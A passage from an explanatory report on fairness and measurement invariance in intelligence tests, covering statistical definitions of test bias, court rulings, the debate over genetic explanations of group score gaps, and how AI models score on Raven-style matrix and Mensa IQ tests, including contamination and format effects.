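No choice of cut-offs removes the conflict. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe a 1971 proof by the psychologist Richard Darlington that the two rules are incompatible unless the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the groups do not differ on the outcome. They add that machine learning researchers later arrived at several of the same definitions of fairness and found similar conflicts between them.

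Cole preferred a rule based on the last row of the table. People who would succeed should have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they belong to. She compared the rules for 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places, with the same gaps and the same line as in the example:

| Rule for choosing 100 people | Minority accepted | Majority accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted outcomes, following Cleary | 4.5% | 23.9% |
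| Acceptance in proportion to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| A fixed preference of half a standard deviation (Darlington) | 20% | 20% |

The choice of rule more than quadruples the number of minority students accepted, even though the test and everyone's answers stay the same. Cole found that her rule only slightly reduced the share of accepted students who would succeed. The largest drop in the five situations she examined was from 88 to 81 percent. But under her rule, about 39 percent of the minority students in this example would fail, compared with 22 percent of the majority students. Whether the opportunity is worth that higher risk of failure depends on how much failing would harm the minority students.

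*A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* points out a further weakness in Thorndike's rule, which is that whoever defines success can make almost any difference in acceptance rates satisfy it. Suppose the college in the example counts people as successes only if their outcome is at least 1.66 standard deviations above group A's average. About 4.8 percent of group A and 1.5 percent of group B would then succeed. That is roughly the same ratio as 50 to 16, so the original cut-offs, which broke the rule, would now meet it.

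Thorndike wrote in 1974 that values are deeply involved in deciding what counts as fair use of a test. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on mathematical definitions of fairness almost stopped after 1976, and Cole concluded in 2001 that it had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test is fair. Mathematics can show whom each rule favours and what its drawbacks are, but not which drawbacks people ought to accept.

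### Two judges and the professional standards

American judges had to rule on test bias without an agreed definition of it. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Judge Robert Peckham barred California from using IQ tests to place black children in classes for pupils whom schools then labelled "educable mentally retarded". Black children were heavily overrepresented in these classes, and Peckham reasoned that an unbiased process would probably not have produced such a large imbalance. He also found that the state had not shown the tests to be valid for placing black children. An appeals court upheld the ban in 1984.

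In *PASE v. Hannon* (1980), a case about similar classes in Chicago, Judge John Grady reached the opposite conclusion. He read the questions in the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests and judged nine of them biased or suspect. He thought these were too few to cause wrong placements, particularly because school staff also considered other information about each child.

The first part of Peckham's reasoning is close to the inference Jensen rejected, that a test is biased because groups score differently on it. His second ground is stronger, because a school that sends a child to a separate class should be able to show that the test identifies children who belong there. Grady's method is a weak test of bias, because a question can look harmless and still be harder for one group, or look unfair and make no difference. A judge would need data on how children answered. Grady's point about other information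 depended on how schools actually used it. Travers, in a paper for the US National Academies, cited evidence that many school systems gave a single IQ score overwhelming weight, although experts had long advised against it.

The main professional guide in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations of psychologists and education researchers jointly publish. Aguinis and colleagues note that the 1999 edition defined predictive bias much as Cleary had and treated fairness as a social concept with several meanings. The 2014 edition makes fairness part of validity. It requires test makers to reduce the influence of anything irrelevant to the ability they want to measure, for all intended test takers. When a test is used to predict performance, someone must also check whether it predicts equally well for different groups, if there is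 reason to suspect a difference between them and the samples are large enough.

The *Standards* treat a gap between averages as a reason to look for bias, but they do not require equal averages. They also say that schools should not base a major decision about a pupil on a single test score, and that norm groups should include the kinds of people with whom users will want to compare their own test takers. The published Indian norms for the Coloured version do not meet that last requirement when testers use them for government-school pupils.

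## Measurement invariance

A gap between two groups' averages is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show whether a score means the same thing in both groups. To find out, psychologists have to compare people from different groups who have the same ability. If these people tend to get the same scores, the test has measurement invariance.

The usual definition comes from the psychologist William Meredith, who published it in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate it in order to ask whether tests made for people suit language models:

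F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

X is a test score, ξ (xi) is the latent trait, and F is the distribution of scores, or how often each score occurs. The left side is the distribution among people in one group who have a certain level of the trait, and the right side is the distribution among everyone at that level. If the two sides match at every level, knowing a person's group does not help predict their score once their level of the trait is known.

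Like freedom from bias, invariance does not require equal averages, because one group may simply have more of the trait.

### The four levels

Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers check the definition with a model of how scores arise. The most common one is a straight line:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the average score of people whose trait level is zero. The loading λ is the number of points that each extra unit of the trait adds. The error ε covers everything else, such as luck and skills that only this test requires. Each test in a set has its own intercept, loading and error.

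Researchers then ask how much of the line is the same in each group. Wilson, Bowden and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-National Generalizability of WISC-V and CHC Broad Ability Constructs*, describe four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

| Level | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests go with which trait | The general pattern of abilities |
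| Metric, or weak | The loadings (λ) | How strongly the trait is related to other things, such as school grades |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts (α) | The groups' average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The spread of the errors (ε) | The averages and spread of the scores themselves |

Suppose the line for group A is 10 + 2ξ. If the line for group B is 10 + ξ, metric invariance fails. A four-point difference between two people then means two units of ability in group A and four in group B. If group B's line is 7 + 2ξ, the loadings match but scalar invariance fails, because people in group B score three points lower than equally able people in group A. Comparing the groups' averages would then mislead, although each group's scores could still predict school grades equally well.

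If only the errors differ, the averages are comparable, but luck affects one group's scores more. A school with a very high cut-off would then admit more people of modest ability from that group. Meredith's definition covers the whole distribution of scores, so in this model it generally requires strict invariance.

To test a level of invariance, researchers fit the model to both groups twice, first letting the relevant numbers differ and then forcing them to be equal. The level fails if the second version fits the data much worse. *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories* (Fuchs, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, uses a common cut-off, under which a level fails if a fit index, where 1 is perfect, drops by more than 0.01. A test that passes may therefore still have small differences between groups. When only a few tests in a set fail, researchers can let those differ and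 compare the groups on the rest, which psychologists call partial invariance.

### Testing single items

Researchers can test measurement invariance for each item. An item shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of solving it. *Child development with the D-score* gives the example of climbing stairs, which a child with no stairs nearby has had less chance to practise than an equally able child who lives near some. Vocabulary items can also function differently over time. Fuchs repeats Wicherts's example that more people could define "terminate" after the film *The Terminator* came out, although nobody had become more intelligent.

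The simplest methods use the total score as a stand-in for ability. Suppose that among people with 20 items correct, 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B solved item 12. The odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in group A and 45 to 55, or about 0.82, in group B, so group A's odds are about 1.8 times as high. The Mantel-Haenszel method makes this comparison at every total score and combines the results into one ratio. A ratio near 1 means the item is about equally hard for people with the same total score in both groups.

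An item can also favour one group among weak test takers and the other among strong ones, and a single ratio may hide this. Logistic regression can detect it because it lets the gap between groups vary with the total score. Another method, SIBTEST, can examine several items together, such as all the matrix items that depend on telling left from right.

A statistical difference between groups does not by itself make an item unfair. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, advise researchers to inspect the content of any item they flag and to consider the size of the difference as well as its significance. If a matrix item is harder for one group because its members rarely distinguish mirror images, the difference has little to do with reasoning. If it is harder because they know fewer strategies for combining rules, it is less clear whether the item is biased or measures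 what it should.

All these methods depend on matching people correctly. If several items are biased against group B, its members' total scores are too low, and researchers will match them with less able members of group A. Researchers often remove the suspicious items from the total and repeat the analysis, but this works only if the remaining items are unbiased.

### A disadvantage that leaves no trace

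The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, shows how badly the matching can go wrong. It gives the chance that a person solves an item, which *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* writes as:

P = exp(θ − β) ÷ (1 + exp(θ − β))

Here θ is the person's ability and β is the item's difficulty. The difference θ − β is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 0.50.

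Take a test of 36 items, all with a difficulty of zero, and two groups whose members all have an ability of zero. People in group A solve each item with a chance of 0.50, so they average 18 correct. Group B reasons equally well, but the format is unfamiliar and makes every item 0.5 log-odds harder. The chance of success falls to

1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.378

and the average to 36 × 0.378, or about 13.6. If scores in the norm group had a standard deviation of 6 items, roughly the figure for the Indian government-school pupils, the gap of 4.4 items would equal 11 IQ points.

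A researcher who sees only the answers has no way to tell that group B is just as able, because

θ − (β + 0.5) = (θ − 0.5) − β

The left side describes people of ability θ facing harder items, and the right side describes people whose ability is 0.5 lower facing the ordinary items. Both give the same chance of success on every item, so no amount of data from the test can distinguish them.

Matching people by total score does not reveal the format's effect, because the format has made no item harder relative to the others. Among people with 18 correct answers, the same proportion in each group will have solved any particular item. Every item therefore passes the test for bias, and the whole gap between the groups' scores appears to be a difference in ability.

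Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, show that the problem extends beyond the Rasch model. In a model where items differ in how sharply they distinguish more able people from less able ones, a group's disadvantage is undetectable if its size on each item is proportional to that sharpness. An equal shift on every item could then be detectable. The linear model has the same problem, because lowering each intercept in proportion to its loading cannot be distinguished from lowering the group's average ability. A test could therefore meet the standard for strict invariance and still put one group at a disadvantage.

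Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that certain items, called anchors, are equally hard for equally able people in both groups. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items are equally hard for both groups and two are easier for group B, by 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher wrongly uses the item with the 0.8 difference as the anchor, the resulting model fits the answers exactly as well as the true one, but the three unbiased items appear 0.8 harder for group B and the group's average ability appears 0.8 higher than it is.

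When no one knows which items are safe anchors, many methods assume that most items are unbiased and choose the explanation with the least total bias. Chen and colleagues prove that this works if more than half the items are unbiased and all items distinguish equally well between ability levels. The assumption makes sense for a test in which a few questions mention unfamiliar objects, but much less for matrices, where every item uses the same grid, shapes and multiple-choice format. Suppose the format made 30 of the 36 items harder for group B by 0.5. The method would treat those 30 as unbiased, underestimate group B's ability by 0.5, and flag the six unaffected items as too easy for that group.

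An invariance test can therefore miss method bias, and only evidence from outside the answers can reveal it. An experiment could give randomly chosen members of both groups thorough practice with the format, using examples that don't teach the rules. If unfamiliarity had caused the whole gap in the Rasch example, group B's average would rise towards 18 while group A's barely changed, but if group B reasoned less well, most of the gap would remain. The experiments with wire models in Zambia and with two versions of a test in South Africa similarly changed the material to see what happened to the gap.

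Unfamiliarity probably affects some items more than others, so invariance tests will often detect part of its effect. A failed invariance test is therefore good evidence that scores are not comparable, but a passed one is weaker evidence that they are.

### Raven's matrices in Africa and across generations

The evidence for invariance is poor in Africa, where some of the largest score gaps occur. The 2010 review by Wicherts and colleagues, which Gonthier summarises, found weaker links with *g* and with other reasoning tests, and little overall support for invariance across cultures.

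A weaker correlation with *g* could mean that λ is smaller, or that λ is the same and the people in the sample differ less in ability. If λ is smaller, metric invariance fails, and a gap of five items represents a different amount of ability in Africa than in Europe. Nobody has shown that the intercepts are equal, which is a stronger objection to comparing averages. Without evidence that they are, an average of 80 on Western norms describes the scores accurately but does not show how well people reason.

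Measurement invariance can also fail between generations. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined rising scores in five data sets. Three were Dutch, including results from the adult Wechsler test between 1967 and 1999. They concluded that invariance across generations was untenable. Some tests, but not others, showed uniform bias, meaning that people of equal ability from different generations would get different scores. A rise in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure therefore could not fully explain the rise in scores.

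Fox and Mitchum found a failure of invariance in Raven's test itself by looking at wrong answers as well as right ones. The usual scoring gives no credit for a half-right answer, such as the cross with two dots in the earlier example. Fox and Mitchum used a version of the Rasch model that gives partial credit, and found that people born around 1940 had worked out more rules than people born around 1990 with the same total score. Total scores therefore overstate how far the older generation lagged in finding rules.

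Such failures can reverse a trend. Fuchs describes a study that used the Wechsler tests and reported falling IQs in France. Gonthier and colleagues found a rise instead when they allowed for items that had changed in difficulty. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, report that gains among Norwegian conscripts did not uniformly reflect a rise in general ability, and that the later decline came mainly from the word and arithmetic tests. They warn against comparing conscripts' scores over time without allowing for changes in how the tests work. Such changes are less of a problem for Brinch and Galloway's estimate of the effect of schooling, because they compared municipalities over the same years, and a change in the test would have affected men everywhere.

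### Where invariance held

Fuchs found strict invariance for the Standard version of Raven's test among 1,223 people in German-speaking countries tested in 2001, 2011, 2018 or 2024. The fit index fell only from 0.981 to 0.978 when Fuchs forced the models to be equal. Scores rose by about 4 IQ points a decade over the whole period, whether Fuchs used raw scores or estimates of the latent trait.

This result covers only half the test. Fuchs had to drop 30 of the 60 items because at least 90 percent of people solved them, which left too little variation to analyse. The comparison between generations is also weaker than the dates suggest. The 2001 and 2024 samples both included people aged 16 to 85, so anyone born between about 1939 and 1985 could have appeared in either. Fox and Mitchum compared people born half a century apart, so the two findings do not conflict.

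Wilson and colleagues found strict invariance for the children's Wechsler test in nationally representative samples of 1,049 French, 1,008 Spanish and 2,200 American children. One of its 15 subtests is a matrix test. Some of the researchers worked for Pearson, which publishes the test, but the samples are large and the result agrees with earlier comparisons between English-speaking countries. It suggests that psychologists can compare children's average abilities between these three countries, although an analysis of subtest scores cannot show whether individual matrix items are biased.

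All three countries have long had nearly universal schooling. Wilson and colleagues also describe a study of adults in Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa who took translations of an American set of tests. The same tests loaded on the same abilities in each country, but the sizes of the loadings differed, so only configural invariance held. They also mention that a memory test showed only configural invariance between the United States and Japan, and that a Wechsler test reached metric but not scalar invariance between French children and French-speaking Swiss children. The Swiss sample was fairly small, which may explain that result.

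The Japanese result does not fit the pattern of invariance holding between groups with similar schooling and failing as their schooling diverges. Too few studies have used the same test in very different countries to establish a rule.

### The argument that group gaps are partly genetic

Some psychologists have argued that gaps in test scores between ethnic groups are partly genetic. The best-known statement of this view is a 2005 review by J. Philippe Rushton and Arthur Jensen, which concluded that there is "some genetic component in Black–White differences in mean IQ" (quoted by Gonthier). *Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences* (Rushton, Bons and colleagues, 2007) applied the argument to individual items in Raven's test. The argument depends on several premises, which need separate evidence.

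Comparing groups' scores on Raven's matrices assumes that the test measures the same ability in every group. Rushton and colleagues compared 11 samples, including twins raised apart, Roma adults in Serbia, and school pupils and students from several ethnic groups in South Africa. Items that were hard for one sample were usually hard for the others, and the average correlation between the samples' success rates on the items was .87. Rushton and colleagues also cite studies in which scores predicted school grades in Kenya and university results in South Africa about as well as elsewhere.

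This is good evidence that people in all the groups were attempting the same task, but it does not show that equal scores mean equal ability. A format that makes every item harder by the same amount for one group does not change the order of difficulty or how well scores predict grades within that group.

The correlation can stay high even when many items are biased. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 log-odds, and bias moves them up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.8, the difficulties in the two groups would still correlate at about .93. Yet a shift of 0.8 changes the success rate of equally able people from 50 percent to 69 or 31 percent.

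Another premise is that differences in general mental ability within each group are largely genetic. Rushton and colleagues cite estimates that genes account for 50 to 80 percent of these differences among white people in rich countries, and report similar figures from the smaller body of research on East Asians and black Americans. Many of these estimates come from comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half as much of the genetic variation. If identical twins have much more similar scores, genes probably account for part of the variation.

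People often misread heritability estimates. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* uses the example of fingers. Genes are essential for growing five fingers on each hand, but most differences in the number of fingers people have are due to accidents, so the heritability is low. Heritability also changes if people's circumstances become more or less equal, and *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* lists treating it as a fixed property of a trait as a common error.

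A simple equation shows why, as Gould objected, heritability within groups does not explain a gap between them:

score = genetic part + environmental part + group shift

The group shift is the effect of anything that everyone in a group shares, such as an unfamiliar test format. It changes every member's score by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the differences between members. If heritability were 80 percent within both groups, a shift of −11 points in one group would leave heritability within that group at 80 percent, even though the shift had produced the whole gap between the groups.

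Jensen and others assumed instead that the same influences, in the same proportions, explain differences within and between groups, an assumption Rushton and colleagues call the "default hypothesis". A serious argument supports it. If heritability is 80 percent on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, environmental effects have a standard deviation of only 6.7 points. If the environmental influences that vary within groups also caused a 15-point gap between them, the lower-scoring group's average environment would have to be 2.2 standard deviations worse, which seems a great deal.

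But the rise in scores across generations shows that such a calculation can mislead. By the same arithmetic, the Dutch gain of 21 points would have required the average environment to improve by about 3 standard deviations in thirty years. The gain still happened, and far too quickly for genetic change to explain it. Fox and Mitchum also note that heritability estimates stayed stable while scores rose.

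The economist William Dickens and James Flynn suggested in 2001 how high heritability and large environmental effects could occur together. As Fuchs explains, they compared mental ability to basketball. A tall child may enjoy the game a little more, practise more, join a team and get better coaching, so a small genetic advantage grows through the environment. When television makes basketball popular, everyone practises more and the average rises. The model is hard to test directly. The generational gains in test scores also come partly from changes in what the tests measure, so they may not resemble gaps between ethnic groups. But they do show that a large gap in a highly heritable score need not have a genetic cause.

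### Gaps on the more heritable items

Rushton and colleagues meant their own data to support a more specific premise, that groups differ most on the most heritable items. In one analysis, they estimated the heritability of each item in the Coloured version from 199 pairs of Canadian twins, aged 5 to 7, and then compared the twins with just over 90 Roma in Serbia, aged 16 to 66. The gap between the twins and the Roma tended to be larger on the more heritable items, with a correlation of .32. In the other, they estimated heritability on the Standard version from 152 pairs of adult twins raised apart. Across all 55 comparisons between the 11 samples, the correlation averaged .40.

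The straight-line model shows why a purely environmental gap could produce this pattern. If the groups differ by an amount Δ in the latent trait, the gap on an item is λΔ. If the trait has a heritability of h² and the rest of the item's variation is not genetic, the item's heritability is λ²h² (with the trait and the item both measured in standard deviations). Suppose h² is 0.5 and poor schooling has caused the whole of a one-unit gap:

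| Loading of the item (λ) | Gap between groups | Heritability of the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Items that measure the trait better have both a larger gap and a higher heritability, so the correlation between the two does not show what caused the gap. Rushton and colleagues found larger gaps on items more closely related to the total score, as this explanation predicts, but they took this as a sign that the groups differ in *g*.

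Rushton and colleagues also found that gaps were larger on items where the environment mattered more, with an average correlation of .47 across the same 55 comparisons. To rule out statistical side effects, they then adjusted for how far each item's success rate was from 50 percent. The correlation with heritability fell to .21, and the one with environment fell to .08, too small to distinguish from chance. One reviewer suggested that this could support an entirely genetic explanation. Rushton and colleagues were more cautious. They accepted that the adjustment might have been too strong, that their correlations did not prove causes, and that twins raised apart may still choose similar environments. Their estimates for single items were also unreliable. When children retook the test a year later, their two answers to the same item correlated at only .16 on average.

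A different premise is that the groups differ in genes that affect reasoning. *Diversity and its causes*, an essay on the geneticist Richard Lewontin, explains that for most traits involving a single gene, people vary much more within groups than between them. This is strong evidence against dividing people into sharply distinct biological types, but it does not settle whether groups differ on average in a trait that many genes influence. Many small genetic differences could add up in one direction or cancel out. Rushton and colleagues did not identify any such genes, so their data cannot show that either happened.

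The claim that genes cause about half of the gap on Raven's matrices therefore rests on the default hypothesis rather than a measurement. The evidence also does not prove that the genetic share is zero.

Environmental influences have better direct support. Longer schooling raises test scores, scores have risen greatly within a few generations, and about half of the gap between Roma and other Romanian children was associated with their parents' education, income and housing. Only the first two findings rule out a genetic explanation, and neither shows how much of a particular ethnic gap the environment causes. Researchers have not established scalar invariance for groups as different as pupils in rural Africa and in Britain, so they do not yet know how large any difference in reasoning is.

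## What AI systems have scored on matrix and IQ tests

When psychologists compare two groups of people, both groups usually take the test in much the same form, but AI systems often take a different version. A tester may put the pictures into words, replace the shapes with digits, or ask for the missing figure without showing any options. Scores vary so much with these choices that a machine's IQ means little unless the reader knows how it was tested.

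### Early programs and generated puzzles

Programs have solved items from intelligence tests since the 1960s, when a student at MIT wrote one for geometric analogies. *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of fewer than a thousand lines that answered common kinds of question, such as number series. It scored close to 100 on several published tests and about 60 on others. Few people considered it intelligent, because it could do nothing else.

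Like Carpenter and colleagues' programs FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN, it followed rules written by hand. Neural networks instead learn from examples, and need far more than any printed test contains. For *Measuring Abstract Reasoning in Neural Networks*, Barrett and colleagues (2018) therefore wrote software that generated over a million matrix items, known as PGM. After training on most of them, their best network solved about 63 percent of new items of the same kind. When the new items used colours or sizes outside the range in the training items, it solved 17 percent, barely more than the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among eight options.

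Zhang and colleagues (2019) followed with *RAVEN*, a set of 70,000 generated items that look more like those in the printed test. People in the study solved 84.4 percent of the items. Within a year a network had reached 91 percent, though much of its success came from a flaw in the answer choices.

The software had made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer. For the earlier item whose answer is a cross with three dots to its right, this method might give the options in the middle column:

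| Option | Wrong options differ in one feature | Options balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | cross, three dots, right | cross, three dots, right |
| 2 | star, three dots, right | cross, three dots, left |
| 3 | ring, three dots, right | cross, two dots, right |
| 4 | cross, two dots, right | cross, two dots, left |
| 5 | cross, one dot, right | star, three dots, right |
| 6 | cross, three dots, left | star, three dots, left |
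| 7 | cross, three dots, above | star, two dots, right |
| 8 | cross, three dots, below | star, two dots, left |

In the middle column, six of the eight options have a cross, six have three dots and five have the dots on the right. Anyone who picks the most common value of each feature gets the right answer without looking at the matrix. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), Hu and colleagues trained a network on the options alone, and it chose correctly about 94 percent of the time.

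They then made a corrected set, I-RAVEN, with options like those in the right-hand column, where every value appears four times. The network trained on options alone fell to about 14 percent. The network that saw the whole item fell from 91 percent on RAVEN to 46 percent on I-RAVEN, so the shortcut had added about 45 percentage points to its score.

### Matrices made of digits

Nobody had trained large language models, the systems behind chatbots, specifically on matrices, and early ones could not process pictures. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, a psychologist gave ChatGPT part of the Wechsler test. It got the maximum score on the questions about general knowledge and about what two words have in common. Its IQ on the verbal questions was 155, but it failed a riddle asking for the name of the father of Sebastian's children. The psychologist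 could not give it the tasks that require eyes and hands.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got round the lack of sight by turning matrices into digits. As Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe the method, each figure became a list of its features, such as type, size and colour, while the rules stayed the same. The first example in this report, with rings, crosses and stars, could become the grid below if 4 stands for a ring, 7 for a cross and 2 for a star, and the second digit gives the number of dots:

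| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 4 1 | 7 2 | 2 3 |
| Middle row | 7 1 | 2 2 | 4 3 |
| Bottom row | 2 1 | 4 2 | ? |

The answer is 7 3. GPT-3, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT, did at least as well on such problems as the university students Webb and colleagues tested. The researchers had written the problems themselves, so the model's training data was unlikely to include them.

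But the translation does part of the solver's work, as the hand-coded descriptions did for FAIRAVEN. It divides each cell into features, always in the same order, so the solver only has to find the rules and keep track of them.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell doubted that the result showed a general ability, and in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) they altered the problems. In one version, they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to another cell. Someone who understands the rules can fill any cell. People's scores hardly changed, but those of the GPT models dropped considerably. In another version, they replaced the digits with other symbols and found no such difference between people and models.

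Lewis and Mitchell also tested letter-string puzzles, and the models did much worse when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order. Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles require counting positions in a list, which language models of the time did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it did about as well as people. That is a good answer for the letter strings, but it doesn't explain why moving the gap in a matrix should matter. These models are now several generations old, so the dispute is less useful as a guide to current systems than as evidence that a model can match people on one layout and fall behind on another that people find no harder.

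### How TrackingAI turns answers into an IQ

Most of the IQ scores that news reports give for AI models come from *Tracking AI*, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. It uses a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. People have 25 minutes to complete the test's 35 matrix items.

Lott first showed models the pictures, and they failed. In early 2024, Google's Gemini Advanced invented a set of equations in response to the easiest item. But Lott noticed that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly from a misread picture. Lott therefore described every item in words, precisely enough that "a smart blind person" could draw it (*AIs ranked by IQ*, 2024). Given these descriptions, ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts.

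The lowest score Mensa Norway gives is 85, which corresponds to 13 correct answers. Lott saw that each answer near that level was worth 3 points and extended the scale downwards at the same rate. On this extended scale, random guessing gives an average IQ of 63.5, so a model that scores in the sixties has shown no detectable ability.

The scale also extends upwards. People receive no score above 145, but a model with 34 correct answers gets 148 and one with 35 gets 151, according to the Chinese news portal 网易 (NetEase), in *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026). All these figures lie on one straight line:

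IQ = 46 + 3 × number of correct answers

Norm tables usually have uneven steps, but here every item adds 3 points, however few people solve it. Near the top, each additional item roughly doubles the supposed rarity of the result. On a normal curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145, one in 1,500 above 148 and one in 3,000 above 151. Checking such ranks would require a norm group of many thousands. The test does not report scores of 148 or 151 for people, so these are projections.

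The site tests more than 30 models and averages each one's latest seven attempts. Some models get the items in words and others get the original pictures, and a news report may not mention which. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1, which worked through a problem in steps before answering, got 25 items right in September 2024. That is a score of 121 on this scale. Its successor, o3, reached 136 in April 2025.

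In the spring of 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported an IQ of 150 for OpenAI's newest model, which corresponds to about two wrong answers out of 245 over seven attempts. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* cites a ranking from the same site that puts the same model at 145, which would mean about 14 wrong answers. The 5-point difference amounts to fewer than two items per attempt. The VentureBeat article is mainly about a different site, AI IQ, which assigns IQs to models based on their results in other AI benchmarks. AI IQ put GPT-5.4 at about 131, without a norm group of people who had taken the same test.

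By late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that works from the pictures had both answered all 35 items correctly in each of their latest seven attempts. Nearly every model solved the first ten items, but only five solved item 35 and only two solved item 33. The test can no longer show which of the two models with perfect scores is better, or whether their successors improve on them.

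### The public test and the unpublished one

Anyone can read the Mensa Norway items online, so they may be in a model's training data. The article in 网易 prints item 33 with the correct option, and Lott's 2024 post includes versions of some items in words as examples. A model trained on these pages could answer correctly from memory. Such contamination, where test items or close copies are in the training data, is hard to rule out because companies rarely publish what they train on.

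After o1's result, Lott wrote a second test and kept it off the internet. According to *AI took a huge leap in IQ*, it was meant to be as difficult as the Mensa test. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* describes it as 100 pattern questions and gives results on both tests from April 2025:

| Model | Public test | Unpublished test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
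| o1 Pro, items in words | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o1 Pro, items as pictures | 86 | 97 | −11 |

The 20-point gap between o3's scores on the public and unpublished tests equals nearly seven items on the public test. Memorising the answers to seven hard items would produce such a gap, but the gap would also appear if the unpublished test were harder. Only scores from people who had taken both could show whether the tests are equally difficult. CryptoSlate also criticised the site for not explaining how it converts scores to IQs.

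The gaps between the two tests range from 31 points to minus 11, whereas a difference in difficulty would lower all the scores by roughly the same amount. If each answer were an independent draw, averaging seven attempts would leave an error of only about 2 or 3 points in each public score, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole range. Some models may have had more exposure to the public items, or the two tests may require different kinds of rule. The last row is hard to explain by simple memorising, although a model may well have memorised an item in words without being able to recognise its picture.

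Scores on the unpublished test have risen since. The Taiwanese outlet ETtoday reported in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 in July 2026, the first results above 130, and that Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable scored 130. OpenAI's best score had therefore risen 20 points in 15 months. Memorised answers to the Mensa items cannot explain that gain, so it is better evidence of progress than the perfect scores on the public test. In September, one of the GPT-5.6 versions, Sol, had a score of 145 on the public test, 9 points above its score on the unpublished one. That gap was less than half of o3's.

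Even a test kept offline can reach AI companies, because Lott has to send them the items to test a model that runs on their computers. The site has done so repeatedly. Companies may also train models on many similar puzzles. That would resemble coaching, which raises people's scores too, and an unpublished test in a familiar format would not detect it.

### Matrix items as pictures

Whether an item is described in words can affect a model's score more than whether it is public. On the Mensa test, o1 Pro scored 122 when the items were described in words and 86 when it was shown the pictures, a difference of 12 items out of 35. Part of the gap is plainly due to difficulty seeing the figures, since a person who needed glasses would also do better if someone described them. But whoever describes the figures also chooses what to mention. Someone who writes "a star with three dots to its right"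 has already separated the dots from the star, counted them and treated their position as important, which leaves less of the problem for the model to solve.

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished test in either form, but results on a larger set of new puzzles suggest that pictures may still hold models back. For *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) collected 1,391 visual puzzles of five types, including matrices, figures to rotate and series to continue. Some use abstract shapes and others realistic images of objects and scenes. They adapted some of the abstract puzzles from public exams, changing the shapes or their number, and wrote the rest. All the models received the puzzles as pictures.

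These are the percentages correct for three of the most capable models available at the time, 17 others and a sample of people:

| | Matrices, abstract | Matrices, realistic images | All five types, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 85.1 | 80.1 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 80.1 | 80.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 89.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1 | 86.3 | 47.0 |
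| 17 other models, average | 28.9 | 46.0 | 26.8 |
| People | 88.3 | 96.7 | 90.3 |

Averaged over the five types, every model scored well below the people. But on abstract matrices alone, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the people was too small to show which was better. The model solved 120 of 141 items at medium effort, and the people, who took only a sample of the items, gave 53 correct answers out of 60. With so few human answers, the true difference could be 10 percentage points or more in the people's favour, or several points in the model's. The effort setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem, made little difference, and the higher setting happened to give the lower matrix score.

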